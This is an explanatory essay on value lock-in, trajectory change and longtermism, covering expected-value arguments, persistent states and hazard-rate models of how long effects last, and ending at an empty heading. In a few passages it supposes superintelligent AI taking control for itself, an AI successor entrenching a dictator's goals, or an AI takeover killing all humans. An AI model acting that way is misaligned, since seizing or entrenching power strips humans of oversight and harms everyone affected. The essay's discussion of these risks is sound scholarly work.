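# Value lock-in and the case for caring about the far future

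## What lock-in, trajectory change and caring about the far future mean

Lock-in is an event that settles some feature of the world for an extremely long time. The feature may be a form of government, a religion or, in the case that has drawn most attention, the values of whoever holds power. For example, a country might adopt a founding law guaranteeing freedom of worship. The law would be locked in if people still lived under it a million years from now, whether because its guardians had become too strong to overrule or because later rulers could repeal it but never wanted to. If a parliament instead repealed it after twenty years, and no trace of it remained a thousand years later, there would have been no lock-in.

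The two laws may have identical wording when they are signed, and they do the same good for twenty years. They differ only in how far into the future they reach. People disagree about whether any real law or moral outlook could reach the far future, and about what that would mean for how to spend effort now. The far future here means the period beyond ordinary planning, from about a thousand to billions of years ahead.

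### Trajectories and trajectory changes

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), he suggested picturing the future as a collection of graphs. Each graph plots, over time, something that matters on a large scale, such as people's wealth, technology or happiness, or how well things are going overall. He called the whole collection the world's development trajectory.

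Three kinds of benefit change the graph of how well things are going in different ways. Curing a child's blindness lifts the curve very slightly for some decades, which Beckstead calls a proximate benefit. The cure may also help the country's economy grow a little faster, so that later developments arrive sooner, which shifts the curve to the left without changing its shape. A trajectory change alters the shape of the curve, making the world better or worse at each later time than it would otherwise have been. EA Forum's *Trajectory change*, a glossary entry on a discussion site about doing good as effectively as possible, gives almost the same definition: a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future. (Read strictly, this would exclude a change that did nothing for a century and then mattered for a million years, so "every point" is best taken loosely.) Preventing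 human extinction would be an extreme trajectory change, and the loss of a well-loved species of dolphin would be a small one.

An event counts only if it meets three conditions. It must be sticky, meaning that its effects last an extremely long time. It must not be inevitable, because an event that would have happened a little later anyway changes only the date. It must also be morally significant. A good harvest fails the first condition. The light bulb fails the second because, as Beckstead notes, somebody else would have invented it if Thomas Edison hadn't. Keyboards might well have had a layout other than QWERTY, which is now hard to replace because so many people have learned it, but QWERTY fails, or nearly fails, the third condition.

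The second test is contingency, the degree to which an outcome would not have come about anyway. Beckstead's candidates for contingent events that changed the course of history include the rise of Christianity, the influence of Marxism and the American Constitution. A particular set of men deliberated over the Constitution and could easily have produced a different document. Now that it exists and has a legal system built around it, it is hard to amend, which makes it a good example of how a founding law can partly entrench itself. It is a weaker example of a change that reaches the far future, since it is less than two and a half centuries old.

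Trajectory change overlaps with a better-known idea, existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a risk of humanity's premature extinction or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Bostrom had argued that anyone with an impersonal concern for humankind should above all try to avoid such a catastrophe. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, replied that Bostrom's premises support a broader conclusion. If what matters is how good the whole future is, then lastingly improving moral norms belongs in the same class of actions as preventing extinction, and which of them deserves more effort is a further question. Bostrom answered, in a comment printed below the post, that getting permanently stuck in a radically poor state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He added that the concept is most useful if likely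 futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary by degrees. The two agree on most of this, but leave open the factual question of how many different long-run outcomes a surviving civilisation could plausibly reach.

### Expected value and washing out

These writers reason about expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. None of them claims to know what will happen in a million years. If a founding law has one chance in a thousand of lasting a million years and otherwise lasts twenty, its expected duration is about 1,020 years, and all but about twenty of those years come from the unlikely case. If the law does the same amount of good in each year it stands, nearly all of its expected value comes from that case too.

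An action washes out when the expected difference it makes fades over time. This can happen even if its actual effects last. A chance meeting today may well change who is alive in ten thousand years, but if nobody has any reason to think those effects will be good rather than bad, the expected difference is zero, and for planning purposes the meeting has washed out.

According to strong longtermism, what matters most about anything we do now is how it affects the far future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) and name Beckstead's thesis as a precedent. Beckstead's formulation was about what matters most "from a global perspective" for the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. He set aside questions of duty and justice, and said he was not very confident in the claim. Strong longtermism requires that some effects of our actions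 last into the far future.

### Defining lock-in

Most later work uses the definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make possible. AGI means machines that do almost all tasks at least as well as humans. Under the report's definition, a feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain time if its outcome was seriously open before then, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability.

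A world federation might be choosing among ten draft constitutions, each with a 10 per cent chance of being in force a million years later. If a meeting of the delegates raises one draft's chance to 95 per cent and leaves the other nine to share the remaining 5 per cent, the lock-in happens at that meeting, even if the constitution takes effect only a century later.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind the uncertainty of an observer far better informed than we are, one who has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course but still treats the weather, or the exact genes of people not yet born, as matters of chance. If the uncertainty were ours, we could "lock in" the future just by forecasting it well. An ordinary person can still be unsure whether an institution is stable in this sense, and can say, for instance, that there is a 50 per cent chance that it is.

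Extinction is a lock-in event on this definition. So is a future in which many independent groups send settlers through space in different directions until no authority could ever coordinate them again. This counts as lock-in even if nobody lives under a rigid order, because the groups can no longer make a common decision.

Global value lock-in is the special case in which the locked-in feature is the values of the powerful. Powerful actors might adopt any of many different values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor in that civilisation will ever adopt values from outside it. The set may contain more than one value system, so the definition does not require a dictator. The three researchers also apply the term to lock-in that eventually ends, provided that it lasts at least millions of years and makes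 a substantial difference to how good the long-run future is. Their example is a civilisation whose values hold until it meets aliens after a billion years.

Nothing in this makes lock-in bad by definition. A permanent ban on slavery would qualify, and so would permanent slavery.

### Why "a state nobody can leave" is a poor definition

In everyday use, "lock-in" suggests being trapped, and several definitions keep that sense. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) of a time when key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". The EA Forum's glossary entry *Value lock-in* describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

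In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill objects to defining lock-in as a state that is impossible to change. Suppose that a small group comes to rule the world and shapes it to its liking for ever. Its members could change their minds at any time but never do. MacAskill considers this one of the central cases of lock-in, but the definition excludes it because change remains possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly worry that "impossible to change" doesn't specify who is unable to make the change. If somebody builds a machine that dislikes the idea of amending the law, there is no good answer to whether the machine is able to amend it. A definition in terms of probability avoids this question.

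Another option is to call a state locked in if it will very probably persist. Formation Research, an organisation that works on lock-in, takes roughly this approach, counting a feature as locked in if it stays the same, within some margin of error, over a long period. It accepts that the Great Wall of China and the pyramids of Giza are lock-ins by this standard, but says they probably have no bearing on humanity's long-term future. MacAskill objects that such definitions are hard to get right. If almost anything counts as "the same state", they include cases that nobody meant to include, but if very little does, they exclude a society stuck in a narrow range of paths that each involve a lot of change, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust.

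So a locked-in world can still change. MacAskill considers what would follow if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In both cases, the system of government might change beyond recognition over the centuries. Yet the two histories might still lead to different outcomes, and lock-in would have happened at the moment that determined which one occurred. A procedure can also be locked in. An institution might be immune to every source of change except one that its founders endorsed, such as a democratic vote. Its policies could then swing back and forth for a million years.

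Finnveden and his co-authors admit that the definition by uncertainty does not distinguish a society that rashly fixes its first guess about how to live from one that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains open to doing so. The observer who has seen a million civilisations would be equally sure of both societies' futures. Most people would want to distinguish between the two when judging them.

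### Persistent path-dependence

MacAskill thinks the uncertainty-based definition is the best available, but notes that it sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" fall. He concludes that lock-in is just a high degree of what he calls persistent path-dependence. An effect is persistently path-dependent if it meets three conditions. It could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently. It will, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole life, assuming that life is long. And it changes the expected value of that civilisation even in the very distant future.

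These conditions closely resemble the three tests for a trajectory change, but the third adds the requirement that someone could predict whether the difference would be, in expectation, for better or worse. A lasting and contingent effect can still fail this condition. Suppose two candidate constitutions would each last forever, and there is no reason to expect more good from one than from the other. Choosing between them would lock in a great deal, but nobody would have a reason to prefer either.

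The concept of persistent path-dependence is also useful for describing actions that don't come close to settling an outcome. A campaigner who raises the chance of a good permanent constitution from 50 to 51 per cent hasn't locked anything in, because the outcome is about as uncertain as before. But she has still raised the expected value of the far future, provided that something later makes the outcome last.

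### Where the idea came from

Economists and political scientists had long written about path-dependence, usually on a scale of decades. The idea that a whole civilisation might become permanently fixed came from separate work. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. Such an agency could in principle keep things as they are. In his 2013 thesis, Beckstead gave reasons to care about lasting changes of every size but said little about what would make them last.

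The physicist Jess Riedel joined the two strands in *Value lock-in notes* (2021), which considered an AGI in the position of Bostrom's singleton. If the AGI's values were stable, they would be locked in. The notes were informal but influential. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this century may be the most important in history, relied on them. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he conceded that lock-in was one of the weaker parts of his case and that no in-depth technical report supported it. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) devoted a chapter to value lock-in and brought the idea to a wide readership. In October 2022 Finnveden posted *AGI and Lock-in*, a long report that provided the in-depth treatment Karnofsky's case had lacked.

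### Valuing the far future and making an effort for it

"Caring about the far future" can mean two things, and confusing them leads to mistakes in arguments about lock-in. Someone may value the welfare of people a million years from now, hoping that their lives go well and thinking it bad if they do not. Or someone may make an effort on their behalf, such as by giving money, choosing a career or drafting a law. *A dilemma on longtermist planning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "care" in the second sense, to mean a deliberate effort to affect the course of future events. It suggests that most people's caring in this sense would decline steeply before their grandchildren's lives are over.

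People can care about something without trying to affect it. Someone may think the massacre of the Cathars in thirteenth-century France was a great evil, and care about it a good deal, without doing anything to prevent it. That is consistent, because no one can change the past. The post's author holds that, without the possibility of lock-in, effort for anything beyond the near future would be irrational for the same reason. That claim is only about effort, so even if it is true, people can still value what happens in a million years.

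## The argument that effort is pointless if nothing lasts

The post *A dilemma on longtermist planning* claims in two sentences that effort for the far future depends on lock-in, as a step towards a worry about the consent of later generations. The post says that if nobody could lock in a change, it would be irrational to care about anything that isn't imminent, since "you would have as little control over the future as the past". It doesn't defend this claim, which seems obvious at first sight. Anyone who accepts it and also doubts that laws, values or institutions can last has to conclude that effort on behalf of the far future is wasted.

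Applied to the far future, with its assumptions spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. To care about a period is to make a deliberate effort to affect how things go in it.
2. It is irrational to make an effort to affect something that one cannot affect.
3. If no change can be locked in, nobody alive now can affect the far future.
4. Therefore, if no change can be locked in, it is irrational for anyone alive now to care about the far future.

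The argument is valid, but it shows only that work for the far future is pointless if nothing lasts. It does not show whether lock-in is possible. People also cannot infer that lock-in is possible from their conviction that such work is worthwhile, because whether it is worthwhile depends on what can last, which only evidence about people, institutions and machines can settle.

Premise 1 uses "caring" only in the practical sense, so the argument doesn't apply to anyone who values the far future without trying to change it.

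Premise 2 should be revised slightly to say that it is irrational to try to affect something if one has no reason to think the effort might succeed. Rescuers who dig through a collapsed house haven't been irrational if it turns out that everyone inside died instantly. They would have been irrational only if they had no reason to think anyone might be alive. Under the revised premise, merely doubting that lock-in is possible doesn't make effort irrational.

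Premise 3 is the most open to challenge. Four kinds of effect look like counterexamples to it.

### Effects that last without locking anything in

Some effects last for centuries and then stop. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 in trust to each of the cities of Boston and Philadelphia, with three-quarters of the money to be released after a hundred years and the rest after two hundred. Greaves and MacAskill recount in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that by 1990 the Boston fund had grown to almost $5 million and the Philadelphia fund to $2.3 million. Franklin designed the trusts to end, so he locked nothing in, but he could reasonably expect to benefit people two centuries later. The post's phrase about what is "imminent" therefore overstates the case. Ordinary durable things like trusts, oak woods and sewers last well into the long period between the imminent and the far future.

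A few ordinary institutions, such as the King's School in Canterbury, which dates from 597, have already lasted more than a thousand years, the point at which the far future begins on the definition used here. An effect with a one in a thousand chance of ending each year has a better than one in three chance of lasting a thousand years, but almost no chance of lasting a million. Premise 3 is therefore false for the nearest part of the far future, though much more plausible for spans of a million years or more.

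Temporary effects can also matter a great deal. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord measures the value of changing humanity's course by the area between two curves, which show how good things are at each moment with and without the change. On this measure, a benefit of 1,000 units a year for three centuries is worth more than a benefit of one unit a year for a hundred thousand years. But the larger benefit falls entirely within the next three centuries, so it is a good reason to care about that period, not about the far future in particular.

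A second kind of effect lasts because each generation chooses to continue the work. Suppose a town founds a library and leaves its successors free to close it. Every generation decides to maintain the building and recopy the books, and the library is still open ten thousand years later. The founders affected the distant future, apparently without anyone locking the library in.

How far such a relay can reach depends on how likely each generation is to carry on. Take a generation to be 25 years. If each one has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the library open, it has about a 13 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years, which is forty generations. A million years is 40,000 generations, and to have even odds of lasting that long, each generation would have to carry on with a probability of about 99.998 per cent. A practice as secure as that is close to being locked in, on the definition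 by probability given earlier, even though every generation was free to drop it. So a relay that runs for a million years is hardly a counterexample at all. (There is another catch. If later generations would have wanted a library so badly that they'd have founded one anyway, the founders changed only the opening date.)

Extinction is a third case, because it is permanent but leaves nobody whose values could be fixed. A person could therefore doubt that any law, religion or moral outlook will last and still have a reason to prevent extinction for the sake of the far future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, defines "persistence skepticism" as the view that the effects of everything short of the extinction of human-originating civilisation eventually fade, including those of world wars and global dictatorships. The paper notes that AI systems built by humans would continue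 a human-originating civilisation, so on this view even an AI takeover that killed every human would not count as its extinction. A sceptic who cared only about the survival of civilisation would have no long-run reason to work on preventing such a takeover.

This shows that *value* lock-in isn't necessary. But extinction is a lock-in event in the broad sense, so the premise holds if "lock-in" is meant in that sense. People who deflect an asteroid don't lock in human survival, since humanity could still die out a century later. Their effort affects the far future because extinction would have been permanent. The same reasoning applies to the post author's preference for keeping options open, since protecting an option matters to people a million years ahead only if somebody could otherwise have closed it permanently.

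Whether preventing extinction gives the persistence sceptic a reason to work for the far future, and how strong a reason, also depends on a moral question. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so they aren't worse off. A persistence sceptic who held such a view would have no reason left to work for the far future.

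The last apparent counterexample comes from the indirect effects of almost any action. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a choice about whether to go shopping on a given day will almost certainly have large effects on the far future. But a shopper has no reason to think that going out today will be better in the long run than staying at home, so the possible long-run effects cancel out in expectation, even though the actual effects last.

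Taken literally, premise 3 is again false, because the shopper changes the far future without locking anything in. The comparison with the past also fails here, since everyone constantly alters the far future by accident but cannot alter the thirteenth century at all. Still, these accidental changes are no use to someone trying to make things better, because nobody can direct them.

### How far the premise has to retreat

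One version of the argument holds in all four cases. If nothing that happens from now on could make a lasting and foreseeably good or bad difference to the far future, then nobody alive now has a reason to make an effort for its sake. The lasting difference may be an extinction, and it may be something that the effort prevents. How durable it has to be depends on how far ahead the effort is meant to reach. An ordinary well-run institution might be enough for a thousand years, but for a million years the difference has to be nearly permanent.

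This version also applies to efforts to speed up progress. If everything happens one year earlier, the gain at any later date is one year's worth of progress. That gain falls to nothing if progress eventually levels off, so it lasts into the far future only if things are still improving then.

The revised premise is hard to deny, partly because it is much weaker than the original. It no longer supports the conclusion that without lock-in we might as well live for the moment, and it is compatible with planning centuries ahead.

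### Why a lasting change may still give nobody a reason to act

Suppose the world will adopt a constitution in fifty years that is certain to stay in force for a million years, so lock-in is guaranteed. A citizen may still have no reason to campaign about the constitution.

The outcome might not be contingent. Perhaps every serious proposal would become the same document after enough argument. In his exchange with Beckstead, Bostrom suggested that, similarly, many civilisations that are good enough may approach the best track over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this idea to a planet's gravity, which captures anything that passes close enough. If Bostrom is right, a small improvement to an already decent civilisation makes no lasting difference, even if the civilisation's destination is permanent. The paper replies that there is no reason to expect only one destination. An immortal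 dictator might find out what is morally best and not care, or might avoid finding out in order to keep his current preferences. This seems a good answer to the claim that convergence is inevitable, but it doesn't show that convergence is unlikely.

The citizen also needs some idea of which constitution would be better. Whether people can ever have that kind of foresight is a large, separate question.

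Finally, the outcome has to depend on what she does. If nobody could lock anything in, everyone's effort would be pointless. Almost no one can lock anything in alone, but one person can still shift the odds, as one voter in a large election can.

Greaves and MacAskill consider a philanthropist, Shivani, who has thousands of dollars to give, not billions. If the effect of money is proportional to the amount, $10,000 does one hundred-thousandth as much good as $1 billion. The good she could do in the short term shrinks in the same proportion, so the comparison between short-term and long-term giving doesn't change. It would change if small gifts were disproportionately ineffective, but they think the reverse is more likely, since sensible funders pay for the best projects first. This argument works for people who have money to give or a career to choose, but not for someone cut off from every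 organisation that might carry the effort further. The post's author starts by assuming that everyone has an equal capacity to lock in changes, but adds that in reality this capacity is very unequal.

Even where all these conditions hold, thinking about the far future might make no difference to what we decide. *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?* (Tristan D, 2024) summarises an objection by Björn Lundgren and Karolina Kudlek, who hold that longtermists haven't shown that the far future changes any actual decision. People could see that abolishing slavery was right from its benefits at the time, and the next few generations are reason enough to avoid a global catastrophe. Lundgren later commented that he and Kudlek don't deny that we can do things that are good for the future, but their point is that we can know these things are good without thinking about the far future.

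That is persuasive about slavery, but less so about how much to spend on unlikely catastrophes. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100, as a benchmark for the best that money can do in the near future. They compare this with the value of searching for the remaining asteroids more than ten kilometres across. If the expected number of future people is 10^24, each $100 spent on the search would add the equivalent of 300,000 lives. If it is only 10^14, each $100 would add 0.00003, about a thousandth of what bednets achieve. A donor who counted only the next few generations would get an even lower figure. The choice between asteroids and bednets therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the future one counts and whether one trusts numbers like 10^24.

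### Steering between persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill's argument for trying to affect the far future starts from the worry that the effects of our actions fade over time. They answer with the idea of a persistent state, or attractor state, which is a condition of the world that tends to last for an extremely long time once entered. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) illustrates this with a golf ball on a windy putting green. While the ball is on the grass, the wind blows it back and forth, and a small push now makes no predictable difference to where it will be in an hour, but if it drops into a hole, it stays there.

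Greaves and MacAskill define a persistent state more exactly. They treat history as a path through the set of all the detailed conditions the world could be in at a single moment. A persistent state is a region of this set where, once the path enters, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" describes a situation in which an action's effects would not fade quickly. There are at least two persistent states, meaning states that tend to last a very long time once the world enters them, and one is significantly better than another. The world isn't in any of them yet, but it might settle into one in the foreseeable future, and we can do something now that changes the probability of ending up in the better one.

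In the simplest case, the expected gain is the product of three numbers:

expected gain = change in probability × difference in value per year × number of years the difference lasts

Suppose a campaign raises the chance of the better state by one in ten thousand, the better state is better by one unit a year, and the difference lasts ten million years. The campaign's expected value is 1,000 units. A project certain to do 10 units of good a year for twenty years is worth 200. The difference usually lasts only as long as the less durable of the two states. Extinction is permanent, for instance, but the benefit of preventing it lasts only as long as humanity would then survive.

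The argument requires much less forecasting than it might seem to. It depends on four judgements: whether the world might soon enter a persistent state, whether an action would change the odds, whether the state would last, and which state is better. Only the last two concern the distant future, and they are fairly easy to make without predicting what will happen in the year one million, just as someone can tell that a ball in a hole will still be there tonight without being able to forecast the wind.

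Asteroids are the clearest example. In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, which by 2012 had tracked more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, at a cost of $71 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by an asteroid of ten kilometres or more would carry a 1 per cent risk of human extinction, and that advance warning would let people cut that risk by a twentieth. The forecast only has to cover asteroids' paths over the next century, because if an impact did wipe out humanity, the chance of humans evolving again would be tiny.

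The other main example is superintelligent AI. Such a system might take control for itself, or a dictator might use it to crush all opposition and then hand power to an AI successor that shared his goals. Either regime might last as long as civilisation does. The argument from persistent states assumes that goals and power might hold for that long, but whether they could is a question of engineering and strategy. Unlike the extinction example, this one gives a the same reason to care to a person who sees nothing bad in people never being born, because there would probably be a very large population whichever AI future came about.

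The recipe works only if the feature that persists is the one that makes the state better. Someone might want a particular country to dominate the world because it protects free speech. But the country could dominate for a million years and protect free speech for only fifty, in which case most of the expected benefit would be lost.

### How confident in lock-in one has to be

None of this requires believing that lock-in is likely. Expected-value reasoning requires only a credence, or degree of belief, above zero. Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 per cent, and that the expected number of future people is 10^14. A gift of £10,000 would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The best short-term charities that help people save about four lives for the same money.

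A reader might accept those figures but think there is only a 1 per cent chance that such a gift could make a lasting difference. The expected benefit would then fall to the equivalent of 100 lives, still 25 times as many as the short-term charities would save. The two would be equal only if the reader put the chance at one in 2,500. So showing that lock-in is doubtful, or even very unlikely, isn't enough to show that effort for the far future is pointless.

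A modest credence in lock-in is enough only if the other numbers in this calculation are sound, and the 0.001 per cent is the weak one. Greaves and MacAskill reach the same figure by assuming a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and supposing that $1 billion would prevent at least one in a hundred of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates. If the chance of catastrophe is instead 0.001 per cent and the money removes only 0.001 per cent of that risk, then $100 does as much good as saving 0.001 lives, far less than it would do if spent on bednets. They consider this combination of estimates unreasonable, but grant that the matter is contentious.

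Some people would object to the whole procedure because they think minute chances of enormous benefits shouldn't decide what we do. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on rejecting this objection. The objection can still apply to a reader who thinks lock-in has a 20 per cent chance of happening this century, because one donor makes only a minute difference.

### Whether the washing out has only moved to an earlier step

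Persistence protects an effect only after the world has entered the persistent state. Before then, the effect can fade like any other. For example, someone might campaign today for a clause in a world constitution that delegates will adopt in fifty years. By then her allies will have retired, parties will have split, and many other people will have run their own campaigns, so she may have no influence left on the vote. The argument from lock-in was meant to show how effects could avoid washing out, but it seems to have moved the problem to the years before lock-in.

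The objection is right that her influence fades before the vote, but that period is short. If her influence halves every ten years, one thirty-second of it is left after fifty years. A campaign that would have raised the chance of a good clause by one in a thousand if the vote were today would then raise it by only one in 32,000. If the clause lasts for a million years, the expected benefit of her effort is still equal to about 31 years of having the clause. If the vote were five hundred years away, her influence would have halved fifty times, and the expected benefit would be far less than a second of having the clause. The persistent state therefore has to be one that the world might enter fairly soon, unless something more durable than a campaign can carry the effort forward.

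Forecasting over fifty years is hard. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney takes seriously the possibility that long-run effects are so hard to predict that the expected value of our actions depends mostly on near-term considerations. Difficulty in forecasting makes the change in probability smaller, but to think it zero, one would have to think the campaign as likely to backfire as to succeed. Greaves and MacAskill think this would be too pessimistic about research on making AI safer, though it might be true of other causes.

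The argument also doesn't require that a state the world could enter within decades be among the best for people living a million years later, which can seem unlikely. If the world is about to settle into either a mediocre state or a terrible one, helping it into the mediocre one may be the best thing anyone can do, because what matters is how much better that state is than the alternative.

None of this shows how much of society's effort should go to the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, but reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is right. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill likewise say they are unsure whether their view would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the most valuable long-term projects.

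### If lock-in becomes possible only later

Suppose nothing can be locked in today, but in a hundred years it will be possible. Deliberate effort now could still make a difference if something preserves its influence until then.

Money is one way to make the effects of present effort last. Greaves and MacAskill propose a public fund with a legally protected mission, which would pay out whenever an opportunity arose to do enough good for the far future. They note that risky investments earned about 7 per cent a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015, and they estimate a 2 per cent chance each year that a future government would misuse the fund. At those rates, the fund would have about a 13 per cent chance of surviving a century, but its expected size after a hundred years would be about 115 times the original sum. If returns were 3 per cent, a more cautious assumption, the expected size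 would be about two and a half times the original.

They regard 2 per cent as a high estimate of the annual risk. At that rate, Texas's Permanent School Fund, founded in 1854, would have had about one chance in thirty of surviving until now. They also say they don't know of many similar government funds that failed. That is weak reassurance, since a fund that collapsed in the nineteenth century is much less likely to be remembered than one that still pays for schools. Saving also can't work over unlimited periods. At the same 2 per cent risk, a fund would have about one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand years, and no investment could go on earning 7 per cent for that long.

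Present effort can also have lasting effects through knowledge. Even if no current project beats the best short-term charities, research might discover one that does, and later governments and donors could act on it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think it is hard to show that the far future is beyond our influence. We would have to show that every present option has a negligible effect, and be nearly certain that no better option will ever turn up or be found through research. Their conclusion seems too quick if the wait for a better option is very long, because research results can also be lost or ignored, but it is more convincing if the wait is a few decades.

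People can also try to influence who will be making the decisions when lock-in becomes possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a dictator who at first has a secure hold on power for only ten years. In that time he finds a way to hold on for another twenty, and within those twenty he acquires AGI, which lets him entrench himself indefinitely. Someone who had kept him out of office at the start would have changed the far future, even though his power was not yet permanent. They would have needed to foresee only that a ruler in power when AGI arrived might be able to stay there.

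The paper suggests several things people could do before such a moment. They could keep power spread among many countries and companies, or encourage wide moral discussion before anyone makes an irreversible choice. They could also gain time, for example by writing treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, or by banning space settlement for a period. Many of these would be worth doing for the sake of people alive today.

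Anyone who waits for a later opportunity risks missing it. Greaves and colleagues give the period before advanced AI is widely used as an example of when a long-term fund might pay out. If that period has already begun, or is shorter than the trustees expect, the decisive choices may be made before the fund spends its money.

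## Mathematical models of how effects fade or last

Greaves and MacAskill assumed that their long-term fund had a constant 2 per cent chance of failing each year, but real chances of failure change over time. A new constitution may be most fragile in its first decade, and a dictator may become harder to remove with each year in office. A model that lets the chance vary is only a little more complicated, and it gives an exact condition for an effect to have some chance of lasting for ever.

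### The hazard rate

The hazard rate, written h(t), is the chance per unit of time that an effect which has lasted until time t ends just then. Let S(t) be the chance that the effect is still there at time t. Over a very short stretch of time dt, a surviving effect has a chance h(t)dt of ending, so

S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)dt).

Multiplying all these factors together, from the start up to time t, gives

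S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds.

The chance that an effect lasts until time t depends only on H(t), the total hazard so far, which is roughly the sum of the yearly risks. The chance that the effect is still there is 37 per cent when the total is 1 and about 1 in 22,000 when it is 10.

An effect, here, is the difference between how things go with an action and how they would have gone without it. It ends when the outcome is undone, or when the same outcome would have come about anyway. Suppose a law on freedom of worship passes by a single vote, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that parliament repeals it. Had the vote gone the other way, there would have been a 1 in 100 chance each year that a later parliament passed the same law. Adding the two chances gives the effect's hazard, or its chance of ending each year, which is about 11 in 1,000. The law lasts for 1,000 years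 on average, but the difference the vote made lasts for only about 91. An effect therefore has a high hazard if the outcome would soon have come about anyway, however durable that outcome is.

If the hazard is constant, the chance of survival is exp(−ht) and the average duration is 1/h. An effect with a constant hazard above zero has no chance of lasting forever. If the hazard falls, the effect has a chance of lasting forever only if the hazard falls fast enough that its total over all future time, H(∞), is finite. The long-run chance of survival is then exp(−H(∞)). The table compares three effects that all start with a hazard of 1 per cent a year.

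| Hazard | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 per cent a year | 1 in 22,000 | practically zero | practically zero | zero |
| Falls as 1/(100 + t) | 1 in 11 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | zero |
| Halves every century | 24 per cent | 24 per cent | 24 per cent | 24 per cent |

In the middle row, the hazard falls towards zero, but the effect is certain to end eventually because the risks add up without limit. In the bottom row, they add up to only 1.44.

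The bottom row describes lock-in mathematically. Nearly all the risk of the effect ending comes in the first few centuries. The hazard never quite reaches zero, but an effect still in place after 500 years has a 96 per cent chance of lasting for ever. In these terms, a lock-in event is anything that reduces the total remaining hazard to a small amount. "For ever" is an idealisation, and the definition of value lock-in given earlier requires only millions of years. But even a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years requires an average hazard of no more than one in a million per year.

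The average duration in the middle row is infinite, because a few extremely long survivals dominate the average. An effect can therefore have an infinite expected duration with no chance of being permanent. Only about 1,600 years of that average fall within the next billion years, so the infinite average matters less than it seems to.

### Reasons for the hazard to fall or stay level

*The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018) applies a model of this kind to human extinction, counting time in centuries. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive about 99 more centuries. A low risk in later centuries might seem to make cutting the risk now very valuable, since there is more future to save.

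Sittler, drawing on unpublished work by Toby Ord, shows that this doesn't follow if the risk is constant. The last percentage points of a risk are usually the hardest to remove, so he assumes that a given effort removes a given fraction of this century's risk. With a risk of r per century and a fraction f removed, the expected duration is

1/r − 1 + f centuries.

Removing all of this century's risk therefore adds exactly one century, whatever r is. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but proportionally less future to save.

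The result is very different if the hazard later falls. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent a century for the next ten centuries and 0.1 per cent a century after that. Halving this century's risk then adds nearly twenty centuries to the expected future. If the 10 per cent risk continued indefinitely, the same reduction would add half a century.

Whether to expect such a fall depends on where the risk comes from. On what Sittler calls the "few causes" view, a handful of things, such as great wars and pandemics, account for most of the danger. If humanity survived for another thousand centuries, that would be strong evidence that it had dealt with them. The alternative is a picture he takes from Bostrom, in which new technologies are balls drawn from an urn and a black ball means destruction. If the urn is bottomless, each draw brings a fresh risk, however well people have learned to handle everything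 they drew before. Even a risk of one in a million per century, Sittler says, would make it virtually impossible to survive a billion years. (The chance would be about 1 in 22,000, so "virtually impossible" is a little strong.)

The risk to civilisation might fall once humanity has invented every important technology. But if 500 of those technologies each carried an independent 1 per cent risk of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving them all would be below 1 per cent. Settling many star systems could also lower the risk, because a local disaster would no longer destroy all of civilisation.

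Both models can also apply to a value or an institution. A regime may face only a few threats, such as invasion, rebellion and a disputed succession, and might remove them one at a time. Or each new generation and each new idea may be another draw from the urn, and so a possible new threat.

### Schwitzgebel's negligibility argument

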